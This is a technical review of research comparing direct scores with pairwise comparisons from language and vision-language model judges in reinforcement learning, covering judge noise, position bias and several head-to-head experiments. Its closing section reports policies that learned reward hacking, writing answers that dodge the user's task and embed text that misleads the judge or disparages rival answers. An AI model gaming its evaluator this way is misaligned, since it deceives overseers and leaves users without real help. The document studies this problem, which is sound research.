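$$\zeta = 1 - \frac{T}{T_{\max}}$$

$T$ is the number of cyclic triples and $T_{\max}$ is the largest number possible, which is 20 for a group of eight. Four cyclic triples in such a group give a coefficient of 0.8. A judge that always chose the longer response would produce no cyclic triples and get a coefficient of 1, even though its choices could be wrong.

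Removing the cycles doesn't reliably help. *Voting with the Graph* (2025) breaks them by discarding as few comparisons as possible before calculating rewards, and reports better results than with ordinary pairwise rewards. But when Gupta and Kumar repaired rankings in a similar way, the repaired rankings agreed with human rankings no better overall than simple win rates did. Breaking a cycle requires deciding which of its comparisons is wrong, which can't be determined from the cycle alone.

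### Why the error rate isn't enough

Two sets of labels with the same number of mistakes can train very different policies. In *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) had three sizes of Qwen2.5-VL compare images from CartPole, a task in which a moving cart must keep a pole upright, and trained policies on the resulting labels. They then repeated the training with labels that were wrong equally often but at random. A return closer to zero is better.

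| Judge | Wrong labels | Return with the VLM's labels | Return with random errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 45.8% | −201 | −2,237 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 7.0% | −158 | −22 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 0.8% | −46 | −23 |

The smallest model got almost half of its comparisons wrong, yet the policy still learned to balance the pole. Flipping comparisons at random at the same rate prevented the policy from learning.

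Li and colleagues explain that most of the VLM's errors were on similar images, such as a pole leaning slightly left and one leaning slightly right. A made-up example shows why this matters. Suppose 90% of pairs are nearly equal and the VLM guesses on them, while it is right 92% of the time on the other 10%. Its overall error rate is

$$0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 0.08 = 45.8\%$$

The Bradley-Terry formula converts 92% accuracy on the clear pairs into a reward difference of about 2.4. With random flips, accuracy is 54.2% on every pair, including those that compare a fallen pole with an upright one, and the difference shrinks to 0.17.

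Elsewhere in the table, at the larger models' low error rates, random errors did less harm than the VLM's own errors, which doesn't fit the idea that VLM errors are always milder. Li and colleagues ran the larger models only once each, so chance may explain some of this. The VLMs could also answer that they were unsure, and the program discarded those pairs, which may have made the remaining labels more useful. In a second task, pushing a ball into a goal with a robot arm, the VLMs were wrong 30% to 46% of the time, and no policy solved the task with either kind of error.

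Errors that follow a pattern can also be worse than random ones. Li and colleagues took correct labels for simulated robots and flipped some of them. With 40% of the labels wrong, a running robot's average return was 309 if the errors were random, 270 if they fell on similar movements, and 2 if they fell on pairs that the reward model could not yet tell apart. Those pairs may differ a great deal in quality, and wrong labels keep the reward model from learning the difference. The training method included a filter for labels that contradict the reward model's predictions, but the filter has little basis for detecting errors when the model has no clear prediction. For a walking robot, errors on similar movements did less harm than random ones, with an average return of 360 compared with 120. The results varied a lot between the five runs.

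An error rate alone therefore doesn't predict whether training will succeed. It matters more whether the judge gets the clear cases right. *Pair Difficulty Matters* supports this for rankings of texts. Across its judges, consistency when the order of the two texts was swapped correlated with the quality of the final ranking at 0.90 for the most different pairs, but only 0.25 for the closest pairs.

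### What the remedies cost

Asking about every pair in a group of eight takes 28 queries, or 56 if each pair is shown in both orders. The program can then average the two verdicts or keep only those that agree. In Xu and colleagues' tests, averaging produced 17% to 44% fewer cycles for GPT-4-Turbo than choosing one order at random. It produced slightly more for GPT-3.5-Turbo, whose two verdicts tended to cancel out, so that a tiny difference decided the winner. Keeping only the verdicts that agree would discard about three quarters of Llama 3 8B's labels. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) uses a judge's internal activations in one order to predict whether its verdict would change in the other. A program with access to the model's internals could therefore make the second query only for doubtful pairs.

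Swapping the order of the answers does not reduce the influence of irrelevant features, because an assertive answer is just as assertive when it comes second. Tripathi and colleagues ran each comparison in both orders, and comparisons still flipped about 35% of the time.

Letting a judge declare a tie requires no extra queries, but the judges in these experiments seldom did so, even when two answers were equally good by design. With Xu and colleagues' judges, the option increased both position bias and the number of cycles. A tie that the program infers from two contradictory verdicts may be more trustworthy than one the judge declares, though it requires a second query.

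Repeating a comparison removes some of the randomness. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, a single verdict matched the majority of 50 repeated verdicts about 87% of the time. Reaching 90% agreement took three tries on average, and 95% took eleven. On the less stable half of the questions, 90% took fifteen tries, and even 50 weren't enough for 95%. A majority vote also discards how close the result was, since 27 wins out of 50 and 50 out of 50 both count as a win. Training on the share of wins keeps that information.

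Setting the model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its output, to zero makes verdicts more repeatable without extra queries. This reduced the average flip rate to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. But a repeatable verdict on a close pair may just be the same guess every time. Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning changed the majority verdict in 5 of 20 cases, and repeating one prompt can't reveal that kind of error. If a reward model will average over many labels anyway, it may be better to query new pairs than to repeat queries on the same ones.

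Dropping close pairs removes the labels most likely to be wrong. The program can identify these pairs by a declared tie, a small gap in scores, or a verdict that changes when the order is swapped. Dropping them discards more data as the policy improves, because more of its attempts are nearly equal. If the program drops every pair in which both drawers are almost open, the reward model may never learn to tell almost open from fully open.

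Filtering for consistency can also increase the share of biased labels. Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs of equally good answers, and in 35 of them one answer is more assertive. If the judge always prefers the more assertive answer but gives inconsistent verdicts on the other 65 pairs, a filter that keeps only consistent verdicts will keep all 35 based on tone and discard most of the rest.

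## Head-to-head experiments in games and robot control

A judge's errors matter only if they change what the policy learns, so the most direct test is to train some policies on scores and others on comparisons. Researchers did this for games and robot control in three experiments published in 2024 and 2025. Comparisons beat scores in two of them, but ratings beat comparisons in the most recent one.

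### Seven tasks with the same judge

Wang and colleagues tested RL-VLM-F on seven simulated tasks. One was CartPole, the pole-balancing task. In three Meta-World tasks, a robot arm opens a drawer, pushes a football into a goal or sweeps a cube into a hole. The other three were folding a cloth diagonally, straightening a rope and moving a container of water to a target without spilling much. They trained policies with each method using five random seeds per task.

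The same VLM gave the scores and the comparisons. This was Google's Gemini-Pro for every task except the cloth, where it performed poorly and OpenAI's GPT-4V took over. Both prompts described the goal in the same words, asked for an analysis first and let the VLM answer that it was unsure. Both methods also had the same query budget:

| Task | Queries per session | Steps between sessions | Maximum queries |
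|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer, football, cube | 40 | 4,000 | 20,000 |
| CartPole | 50 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| Rope, water | 100 | 5,000 | 12,000 |
| Cloth | 50 | 1,000 | 500 |

The last column gives the maximum number of queries. At 40 queries every 4,000 steps, a run would need 2 million steps to reach a limit of 20,000. OpenAI's quota for GPT-4V limited the cloth task to 500 queries.

On all seven tasks, policies trained on comparisons did better than policies trained on scores. They pulled the rope fully straight, which no policy trained on scores or similarity rewards did. They also moved the water to its target without spilling any, while the other policies left the container where it was or spilled a lot.

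Wang and colleagues also trained policies on comparisons derived from each benchmark's own reward formula, so these labels contained no VLM errors. Policies trained on the VLM's comparisons did at least as well on every task except the cloth task. They did better on the cube task, possibly because the formula also rewards grasping the cube, which isn't necessary for pushing it into a hole. The VLM's mistakes therefore seem to have done little harm to the policies' performance.

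Most of those mistakes were on close pairs. Wang and colleagues sorted the image pairs into ten groups by the difference in true progress between the two images. As the difference grew, the VLM gave more correct labels, fewer wrong ones and fewer "no preference" answers. The trend was clearest for the CartPole, drawer and football tasks. On every task, correct labels outnumbered wrong ones overall.

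### A fitted score that stayed at zero

To see what the reward models had learned, Wang and colleagues ran them on recordings of an expert completing the three Meta-World tasks. A good reward should rise as the expert makes progress. The reward fitted to comparisons rose with many dips, but on the drawer and football tasks it was highest when progress was greatest. The reward fitted to scores stayed at zero throughout the drawer task.

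Wang and colleagues think the VLM gave most images a score of 0 during training, so the reward model learned to predict 0 for everything. Suppose 98% of the images get 0 and the rest get 0.5. Predicting 0 every time then leaves an average squared error of only

$$0.02 \times 0.5^2 = 0.005$$

so the reward model has little to gain by learning what the other 2% have in common. Comparisons are less exposed to such an imbalance.

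The scoring method may have been weaker than it needed to be. Its prompt defined 1 as achieving the goal but didn't describe what a 0.3 or a 0.5 looks like, so a VLM could reasonably give 0 to any drawer that wasn't open. The training also didn't give extra weight to the rare higher scores. Both methods made the same number of queries, but each comparison used two images, so the comparisons covered up to twice as many images.

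### Web pages, word puzzles and dungeons

Klissarov and colleagues tried a wider range of tasks in October 2024. They used five of the harder tasks from MiniWoB, a set of small web pages on which an agent has to do things like tick the right boxes or play noughts and crosses. They also used NetHack, the same three Meta-World tasks, and Wordle, in which the agent guesses a hidden word from coloured hints about its earlier guesses. Llama 3 judged the text, and PaliGemma, a small open VLM from Google, judged the Meta-World images. They averaged the results over ten seeds.

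The model either scored an observation directly, rating progress toward the goal from 0 to 5, or compared two observations and picked the one that showed more progress, or neither. Comparisons were the only method that produced a useful reward in all four domains. Direct scores did almost as well on MiniWoB, where episodes are short, but much worse in harder, more open-ended settings such as NetHack. Similarity rewards did worst overall.

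On the cube task, PaliGemma's comparisons gave a useful reward, but policies trained on it succeeded only 15% of the time. Training PaliGemma further on about 100 of the task's images, with captions from GPT-4o, raised the success rate considerably, which suggests that the model had trouble understanding the images. Klissarov and colleagues report that rewards from comparisons matched human-written ones on average across the domains, at 89.9 against 86.3, but the Meta-World result in that average came after the extra training.

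The experiment also changed two things at once, because it gave the scores directly to the agent but used the comparisons to train a reward model first. A reward model can average out random errors, but an agent that receives the scores directly gets every error in full. If each score has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1 point, the error in the undiscounted total over $n$ steps has a standard deviation of √n points, which is about 2.2 after 5 steps and 32 after 1,000. The benefit of a decision worth 2 points would be fairly easy to detect over a few attempts at the 5-step episode, but would take a great many attempts to detect in the 1,000-step one. This is consistent with scores doing nearly as well as comparisons on MiniWoB and much worse in NetHack, although those tasks differ in many other ways.

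Separating the effects of the two changes would require a reward model fitted to the 0-to-5 scores. Wang and colleagues fitted one to their scores, and comparisons still worked better, so the missing reward model may not fully explain the difference. But their fitted scores had a separate problem, at least on the drawer task.

In the Meta-World experiments, the comparison prompt that Klissarov and colleagues print asks the VLM whether the first image satisfies the task, then whether the second does, but doesn't ask it to choose between them. Presumably an image with a "yes" beats one with a "no", and two equal answers make a tie. This is closer to rating each image on a two-level scale and turning the ratings into preference labels. The result is therefore weak evidence that a VLM judges robot images better side by side than one at a time.

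Klissarov and colleagues also looked at why their reward helped. In a small grid world, an agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The reward model trained on comparisons gave credit for the key and the door, and the agent learned in a fraction of the steps it needed when only the goal was rewarded. In Wordle, the learned reward correlated almost perfectly with the *value function* of a near-optimal player, which is the reward the player can still expect from a given position. These results explain why it helps to judge intermediate steps, but not why comparing would be better than scoring, because an accurate score for progress should have the same benefit.

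### An experiment that ratings won

*Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models* reports the opposite result. Luu and colleagues tested their rating method, ERL-VLM, against RL-VLM-F, using Gemini 1.5 Pro for both the ratings and the comparisons. They used the three Meta-World tasks, with 10,000 queries for each method, and ALFRED, a simulated home in which an agent follows instructions such as "Pick up the spoon from the counter". In ALFRED, the agent had to learn 20 tasks in ten kitchens from 1,500 queries, or 75 per task. Each result is an average over three runs.

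Luu and colleagues grouped the ALFRED tasks into four types: picking up an object, putting it somewhere, cooling it and cleaning it. Across these four types and the three Meta-World tasks, ERL-VLM did better than all the other VLM-based methods on six and about as well as RL-VLM-F on the seventh, the Meta-World drawer task. In ALFRED, policies trained on comparisons learned almost nothing.

The four ALFRED wins are not independent. Each kitchen has two instructions, the first is always to pick something up, and the agent gets the second only after completing the first. On the project's website, Luu and colleagues explain that RL-VLM-F failed to pick up the objects and so never reached the other tasks. A fairer count would be one win in ALFRED, two in Meta-World and a tie on the drawer task. The football win is also less certain than it looks, because RL-VLM-F did worse there than in Wang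 and colleagues' own experiments, while it came close to its original results on the other two Meta-World tasks.

### Whether the comparison method got the same help

Luu and colleagues gave both methods the same kind of visual input. In Meta-World, the VLM judged single images. In ALFRED, they showed it segments of several images with the actions between them and, for both methods, prompted it to analyse each step.

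The two methods had equal query budgets, but a rating query could supply more labels than a comparison query. The rating prompt for ALFRED asked for a separate rating of every step in the segment. In one published example, the agent walks to a coffee maker and picks up a mug, and the VLM rates ten steps "bad", one "average" and one "good". A comparison of two such segments produces one label. If the program trained on all the individual ratings, that one rating query supplied as many labels as twelve comparisons.

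The rating prompt also gave the VLM more guidance than the comparison prompt, which only stated the goal. It defined "average" to include steps that matter for reaching the goal, such as when the target object comes into view. An agent that has to find a mug in a kitchen spends most of its time without the mug in its hand, so telling the VLM that seeing the mug counts as progress could make a large difference.

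In Meta-World, the comparison and rating prompts described two of the three goals differently. For the cube, the comparison prompt kept Wang and colleagues' phrase about minimising the distance to the hole, while the rating prompt said to place the cube on the hole. The two prompts used almost the same wording for the drawer, and neither method was clearly better on that task. With so few tasks, the link between wording and results could be a coincidence.

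In the main experiment, the comparison method, RL-VLM-F, didn't use the absolute-error loss that makes ERL-VLM less sensitive to wrong labels. Luu and colleagues tested RL-VLM-F with this loss separately and found that it improved only slightly. They suspect that comparisons suffered less from wrong labels than from pairs with no clear winner, which a more robust loss can't do much to fix.

Ratings depended much more on this kind of help. When Luu and colleagues removed both the absolute error and the balanced sampling, ratings did worse than the full ERL-VLM on the Meta-World tasks. On the drawer task, the full method only matched comparisons, so plain ratings presumably did worse than comparisons there. The real-robot tests don't show whether ratings or comparisons work better, because they tested ERL-VLM against imitation and a sparse reward but not against comparisons.

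### What each experiment held constant

| | RL-VLM-F | Klissarov and colleagues | ERL-VLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternative to comparing | Score from 0 to 1 | Score from 0 to 5 | A few named levels |
| Same judge for both methods | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reward model for both methods | Yes | No, only for comparisons | Yes |
| Equal number of queries | Yes | No, scores go directly to the agent | Yes |
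| Equal number of labels | About equal, apart from ties | No | No, many ratings per query in ALFRED |
| Same description of the goal | Yes | Mostly | Differs on two Meta-World tasks |
| Loss for scores or ratings | Squared error | None | Absolute error with balanced batches |
| Loss for comparisons | Cross-entropy | Cross-entropy | Cross-entropy |
| Runs per result | 5 | 10 | 3 |
| Better method | Comparisons on 7 of 7 | Comparisons, but close on MiniWoB | Ratings on 6 of 7 |

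In RL-VLM-F and ERL-VLM, the researchers' own method performed better. In the third experiment, the better method was one that Klissarov had already used in Motif with other colleagues. Researchers naturally spend more time on the prompts and settings of their own method, which may explain some of the difference.

### Fineness of the scale

The winning ratings used only a few levels, while the losing scores ranged from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 5. Perhaps VLMs can judge single images well as long as the scale is coarse. ERL-VLM's results are consistent with this, since four levels did worse than two or three.

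Luu and colleagues also had Gemini rate an expert's recording ten times at temperature zero. On the drawer-opening task, a three-level scale gave the most consistent ratings. With four levels, Gemini sometimes rated a successfully opened drawer "bad" or even "very bad". It also sometimes rated an open drawer "bad" with only two levels, so a coarser scale isn't always better.

The fineness of the scale also can't explain why Wang and colleagues' fitted score stayed at zero. If the VLM gave 0 to nearly every image, it was already using the scale coarsely. None of the experiments compared a 0-to-1 score with a three-level one under the same training method, so the effect of the scale remains uncertain.

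### The number of labels

Luu and colleagues attribute the comparison method's failure in ALFRED to the small budget, since each comparison carries little information. In the best case, a comparison without ties carries one bit, the information in an evenly balanced yes-or-no answer. A rating on three levels can carry up to $\log_2 3 = 1.58$ bits, but only if all three levels are equally common. If 90% of the ratings are "bad", 8% "average" and 2% "good", the average is

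$$0.9\log_2\frac{1}{0.9} + 0.08\log_2\frac{1}{0.08} + 0.02\log_2\frac{1}{0.02} = 0.54 \text{ bits}$$

A single early rating may therefore be less useful than a comparison. The advantage of ratings in ALFRED more likely came from getting a whole list of them per query.

About 1,000 of the 1,500 queries were also used to train the reward model before the agent started to learn. The stored data then came from three human demonstrations per task, and RL-VLM-F compared segments that had the same instruction. Many of its early pairs probably came from two successful demonstrations, which would be hard for a VLM to tell apart. Ratings could still separate the early steps of a demonstration from its last step.

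Comparisons can beat individual scores even with few queries, as they did on Wang and colleagues' cloth task (500 queries). On the Meta-World tasks, ratings beat comparisons with 10,000 queries, so a shortage of labels is unlikely to explain that result.

### Single images or segments

In all three experiments, the VLM judged single images on the Meta-World tasks, so the use of segments can't explain why the results differ there. Segments may have mattered in ALFRED, because the reward model has to infer from one label for a pair of 12-step segments which steps made the difference, while a list of ratings identifies those steps.

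Comparing segments can help in other settings. Klissarov and colleagues removed the part of Motif that reduces the reward for repeated messages in NetHack, and instead asked the language model to prefer varied play. This worked when the model compared sequences of messages and the reward depended on what had happened earlier. A reward based only on the current observation did badly, since one message doesn't show whether the agent keeps repeating itself. The approach also failed when they collected all the labels before training.

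### The loss and the balance of the data

All three experiments included the drawer task, and its results suggest that how the reward model learns from single judgements matters a great deal. With ordinary squared error, the reward fitted to scores stayed at zero. Ratings also trained poor policies when the reward model used ordinary cross-entropy and random batches, but they did as well as comparisons when it used balanced batches and absolute error. Scores and ratings had much the same problem because almost every early image showed a shut drawer.

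This would explain why comparisons beat scores in one experiment but didn't beat ratings in another. Comparisons are fairly balanced without correction, which gives them an advantage over uncorrected scores, but that advantage may disappear once training corrects the imbalance. The explanation would be much stronger if someone had applied the same corrections to the 0-to-1 scores, but neither Wang and colleagues nor Luu and colleagues did. It also explains little about NetHack, where the scores weren't used to train a reward model.

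### The strength of the judge

The ratings came from Gemini 1.5 Pro, a stronger model than the Gemini-Pro that Wang and colleagues used for most of their scores. Perhaps weaker models can compare images but not score them, while newer ones can do both. When Luu and colleagues reran RL-VLM-F, which relies on comparisons, with the stronger model, its results on the drawer and cube tasks stayed about the same. But nobody tested how well Gemini-Pro would have rated the images.

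How well VLMs compare still depends heavily on the model. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VLM-AR3L*, gave several models 100 pairs of images per task, with the first image better in half of the pairs and the second in the other half. The results for the three Meta-World tasks include these:

| Model | Football | Cube | Drawer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 87% | 87% | 84% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 60% | 81% | 65% |
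| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 65% | 79% | 56% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 55% | 52% | 67% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| CLIP | 56% | 47% | 7% |

A model that always chose the same position would be right exactly 50% of the time, and Gemma may have done this. CLIP scores each image by its similarity to the goal instead of comparing images. Its 7% accuracy on the drawer is far worse than guessing, so its scores must be strongly biased toward the wrong order. Reversing them would make them right about 93% of the time.

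A weak model's comparisons may not yield a usable reward. In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026), small VLMs chose the second image in at least 80% of their labels in all four Meta-World environments. When the labels were close to chance, RL-VLM-F produced worse policies than a simple reward for success.

These accuracy tests don't include generated scores or ratings, so they don't show whether a stronger judge gains more from comparing or from scoring.

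### Repeats with newer models

The closest thing to a repeat is a 2026 experiment by Ni and colleagues, who ran both RL-VLM-F and ERL-VLM on ten simulated tasks with Gemini 2.0 Flash as the judge. They trained policies with the same settings for every method and averaged each result over three runs. The two methods were baselines for CoRe, and their main conclusion is that CoRe did better than existing methods. The experiment did not include any version of the 0-to-1 scores. As of October 2026, no one appears to have published a repeat that uses a newer VLM for both raw scores and comparisons and trains policies for these tasks on each.

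Recent work has mostly tried to improve comparisons. *SPEAR* (2026) builds on RL-VLM-F and aims to make fewer queries to a VLM that may decline to answer. Chen and colleagues address a problem that better labels can't solve. If an agent has to keep moving clockwise around a ring, no fixed reward for each position can make every step look like progress, because the agent eventually returns to where it started. They trained a second network to compare the current image with an earlier one and reward the agent for moving in the right direction. Both networks learn from the same comparisons, so the work doesn't test whether comparing is better than scoring.

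A repeat would also need harder tasks, because RL-VLM-F reached 100% success on CartPole, the rope, the water and all three Meta-World tasks in Chen and colleagues' tests. Even CLIP's similarity reward reached 100% on CartPole, the rope and the football, although Wang and colleagues had found that it solved only CartPole. These results somewhat overstate typical performance, because they come from the best checkpoint of each of three runs, with five test episodes per checkpoint. Four Minecraft tasks, such as milking a cow or fighting a spider, leave more room for improvement. RL-VLM-F succeeded on 29% to 53% of attempts there, while Chen and colleagues' combination of the two networks succeeded on 52% to 95%.

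## Head-to-head experiments in language-model training

Researchers who train language models have also set scores against comparisons, and their results conflict too. An early experiment favoured scores.

### Direct scores in the RLAIF project

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) trained PaLM 2 XS, a small Google model, to summarise Reddit posts and used the same model as the judge. In one version, the judge compared pairs of summaries, and a reward model trained on its preferences supplied the reward. In the other, the judge scored each summary from 1 to 10 as the policy wrote it. The reward was the average of the ten possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gave to each and rescaled to between −1 and 1. People then ranked the resulting summaries.

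| Which policy people preferred | Share of cases | Corrected for length |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons over the starting policy | 68% | 59% |
| Direct scores over the starting policy | 74% | 65% |
| Direct scores over comparisons | 60% | 56% |

The correction estimates how often people would choose a summary if both were equally long. Direct scores stay ahead, by less.

Only the scoring version had the judge rate summaries as the policy produced them. The comparison version used a reward model trained on a fixed set of summaries, so the reward model could go out of date as the policy changed. Lee and colleagues credit the improvement to avoiding this problem and to removing the reward model as a middle step. They don't claim that scoring is easier than comparing. They also didn't train a reward model on the 1-to-10 scores, which would have shown how much the live judging mattered.

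PaLM 2 XS was also a poor comparer. It agreed with people on only 62.7% of pairs, and when the two summaries were swapped, it chose the same position in 56% of cases, nearly always the second. The project averaged the results from both orders, which turns many such verdicts into near ties. The much larger PaLM 2 L agreed with people on 78.0% of pairs and chose the same position after the swap in 18% of cases. Scoring may therefore have done better than comparing because PaLM 2 XS was too weak to compare summaries well.

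### Elo-Evolve and its own table

Zhao and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion with Elo-Evolve. When they trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, scores did worst, comparisons with one fixed opponent did better, and comparisons with opponents chosen by Elo rating did best.

The experiments used two tests that rely on language-model judges. AlpacaEval 2.0 measures how often the judge prefers the policy's answers to those of a reference model, and its length-controlled version is meant to correct for the judge's bias toward long answers. MT-Bench scores answers out of 10. Each cell below shows results after 100, 300 and 500 steps, with AlpacaEval win rates in percent.

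| Training | AlpacaEval, plain | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores | 41.30, 47.76, 49.01 | 34.95, 33.23, 37.41 | 7.81, 7.91, 7.79 |
| Against Qwen2.5-14B | 46.40, 45.84, 48.20 | 35.11, 34.98, 35.84 | 7.98, 7.99, 7.99 |
| Against Qwen2.5-32B | 45.90, 47.20, 51.18 | 36.18, 34.46, 35.55 | 7.79, 7.96, 7.89 |
| Against Qwen3-8B | 44.04, 44.22, 46.46 | 35.90, 32.63, 34.26 | 7.81, 8.15, 7.86 |
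| Elo-Evolve | 46.21, 48.07, 51.18 | 36.07, 35.02, 38.03 | 8.03, 8.04, 7.82 |

Before training, the policy had a plain win rate of 33.35%, a length-controlled one of 33.59% and a mark of 7.84 on MT-Bench.

At step 100, the comparison runs were ahead of the score run on AlpacaEval. By step 500, the claimed order didn't hold on any of the three measures. The score run had a higher length-controlled win rate than all three runs trained against a fixed opponent, and a higher plain win rate than two of them. On MT-Bench the score run came last, but Elo-Evolve was next to last. Zhao and colleagues call the score run unstable and say it declined between steps 300 and 500, but both of its AlpacaEval win rates rose over that period.

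The scores came from WorldPM, a reward model trained on human preferences with the Bradley-Terry model, not from a language model asked to rate answers. Both sides of the experiment therefore rest on comparisons, but the scores used human comparisons through a reward model, while the live comparisons came directly from Qwen3-14B. In the noise measurement, Qwen3-14B did little better than chance on close pairs.

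Zhao and colleagues describe a penalty for overlong answers only for the comparison runs, so the treatment of length also differed. Even so, at step 500 the length-controlled figure was 12 to 16 points below the plain figure for the comparison runs with fixed opponents, and less than 12 points below it for the score run. Before training, the two figures were nearly equal. Longer answers therefore seem to account for at least as much of the gain from comparisons as of the gain from scores.

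Zhao and colleagues give a doubtful explanation for Elo-Evolve's drop on MT-Bench at step 500. They say that Qwen3-8B, its main opponent by then, had itself declined from 8.15 to 7.86, but those are the scores of the policy trained against Qwen3-8B. Qwen3-8B's own answers came from a stored file, so they couldn't get worse. Both policies may have started to learn the judge's quirks.

The results also depend heavily on the learning algorithm. In a further run, Direct Nash Optimization (DNO) also used Qwen2.5-14B as the policy's opponent, but it learned from winning and losing answers with a contrastive loss. Its final plain win rate was 32.48%, below the untrained policy's, while GRPO reached 48.20% against the same opponent.

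### One judge and several kinds of reward

The baselines in *Tournament-GRPO* provide a better controlled test. The policy, again Qwen2.5-7B, searches the web and writes long answers to research questions. Every method used the same judge (Qwen2.5-72B), prompts, number of responses and training steps, and differed only in how it turned the judge's output into a reward. In most methods the judge used a list of criteria that GPT-4o had written for each question.

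| Reward | After 600 steps | After 1,100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| One overall score | 38.60 | 32.14 |
| Scores on each criterion | 42.79 | 41.20 |
| Scores on each criterion, with GDPO | 40.61 | 50.71 |
| Share of comparisons won | 46.25 | 50.57 |

The untrained policy scored 32.13. Training on a single overall score first improved the policy, then returned it to its starting level. The policy improved fastest when trained on comparisons, but training on criterion scores had caught up by the end when it used GDPO, a variant of GRPO that standardises each criterion separately before adding them up. In ordinary GRPO, a criterion on which the responses barely differ can have almost no effect when another has a wide spread.

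This resembles the drawer experiments, where single judgements trained poor policies until someone corrected how the reward model learned from those judgements. Here, changing the arithmetic but not what the judge saw improved the result by about nine points.

The decline with the overall score may also be partly due to noise, which GRPO amplifies when it divides by the spread of the scores. Dr. GRPO, a variant without that division, performed poorly throughout with the same kind of score, but it rose slightly, from 35.95 to 37.38.

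In the tournament method, the judge picks winners in knockout rounds, and each response is rewarded for its wins. The best two versions scored 52.28 and 55.09, well above the other methods in the table. But scores for the ten versions tested ranged from 46.04 to 55.09 after 1,100 steps, without much pattern, and averaged 51.8, about a point above plain comparisons. The version with the fewest comparisons does look useful. It runs a single knockout among eight responses, which takes 7 comparisons instead of the 28 needed for all pairs, and its final score was 50.20.

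Given that much variation, a difference of a few points between methods is weak evidence that one is better. The same judge supplied the rewards and scored the final test, so some of each gain may reflect that judge's preferences.

In a company-style training run described in *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), comparing responses with a fixed "anchor" response also gave a better reward in GRPO than scoring them separately. The separate scores in each group covered only about a quarter of the available range. In the comparisons, the judge chose one of five levels, from strongly against the policy's response to strongly for it. Using the judge's underlying probabilities instead of its chosen level failed because marginal differences then earned almost the full reward. The policy's response appeared in the same position in every comparison within a group, so a preference for that position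 affected all the group's responses alike, and GRPO largely cancelled it.

### A scoring judge built for training

*CE-RM* (Hu, He and colleagues, 2026) argues that the field relies too heavily on comparisons. Judges that compare do well on benchmarks, most of which consist of pairs, but the paper argues that they help less in training. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, similarly calls scores the more natural fit for GRPO and recommends comparisons where scores are unreliable.

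Part of the argument is about the computation needed to compare every pair, which slows training but doesn't make the reward worse. Judges also don't always do better on benchmarks when comparing than when scoring. Hu and colleagues list results for J1, a judge that can do both. On one benchmark, its 70B version was right 72.9% of the time when comparing and 65.0% when scoring, but on another it was right 60.0% of the time both ways. The 8B version did better by comparing on the first benchmark (59.2% against 53.8%) and much worse on the second (42.0% against 57.7%).

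Their own judge, CE-RM-4B, scores one response at a time from 0 to 10 in half-point steps. Before seeing any response, it writes a list of criteria from the user's request alone. It can then apply the same criteria to every response in a group, which gives separate scores some of the common standard that a comparison has. When a larger model, Qwen3-Max, judged this way, its accuracy rose by 0.6 points on a benchmark with two responses per request and by about 3 points on benchmarks with four and six.

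Hu and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B for 250 steps using GRPO with groups of eight responses. They tested it on Arena-Hard, where a language model compares the policy's answers with a baseline's.

| Source of the reward | Original Arena-Hard | Version 2, hard prompts | Version 2, creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 66.5 | 9.8 | 14.4 |
| CompassJudger-1 32B | 74.7 | 13.6 | 39.4 |
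| Similar judge without shared criteria | 72.1 | 13.5 | 39.9 |
| CE-RM-4B | 77.6 | 18.2 | 49.1 |

Most of the margins of error are around two points, so CE-RM-4B's lead is fairly solid. Its gains over the judge without shared criteria support the use of shared criteria. The experiment shows that a better scorer trains a better policy, but because all three judges gave scores, it doesn't show whether a good comparer would have done as well.

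### Judges that reason and judges that don't

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when a policy trains against a judge for a long time. They used a strong model, gpt-oss-120b, as the "gold-standard" judge. It scored about 164,000 responses from 0 to 9, and they trained smaller Qwen3 models to imitate it. They then used these smaller judges to train policies with GRPO and evaluated the results with gpt-oss-120b. By construction, any gap between the training reward and the gold-standard score comes from the smaller judge's errors.

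Some of the small judges gave a score immediately. Others, which had learned from the gold-standard judge's reasoning, wrote out their reasoning before scoring. Policies trained with either kind of judge eventually earned almost the maximum reward from that judge.

With judges that didn't reason, the gold-standard scores rose and then fell sharply, a pattern known as *reward hacking*. The policy had learned to get high scores from its own judge in ways that the gold-standard judge didn't reward. A larger judge delayed the fall but didn't prevent it. With the 4B and 8B reasoning judges, the gold-standard scores kept rising, slowly at first and then quickly after about 700 to 1,000 steps.

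Liu and colleagues read the answers and found that the late success was another form of hacking. In the 100 examples they checked from one policy, the answers consistently avoided the user's task and included text that misled the judge into giving a high score. The gold-standard judge still gave such answers high scores after they changed its instructions to warn against the pattern. The pattern also misled GPT-4.1, the judge on Arena-Hard, where this small policy scored 89.6% in creative writing, ahead of several far stronger models.

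The reasoning judges had presumably learned the weaknesses of the gold-standard judge, gpt-oss-120b, along with its reasoning, so answers that fooled them also fooled it. Judges that learned to reason without seeing gpt-oss-120b's reasoning also led to reward hacking, but the answers that exploited them didn't fool gpt-oss-120b.

Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment on a smaller scale, using judges that compared responses. The judges were 8B models, the policy was Llama 3.1 8B, and each response's reward was its win rate against the others in its group. As before, the policy trained by a judge without reasoning did badly with the gold-standard judge, while the policy trained by a reasoning judge did very well by misleading the gold-standard judge. Some of the misleading text made the rival answer look worse, which can work only on a judge that sees both answers.

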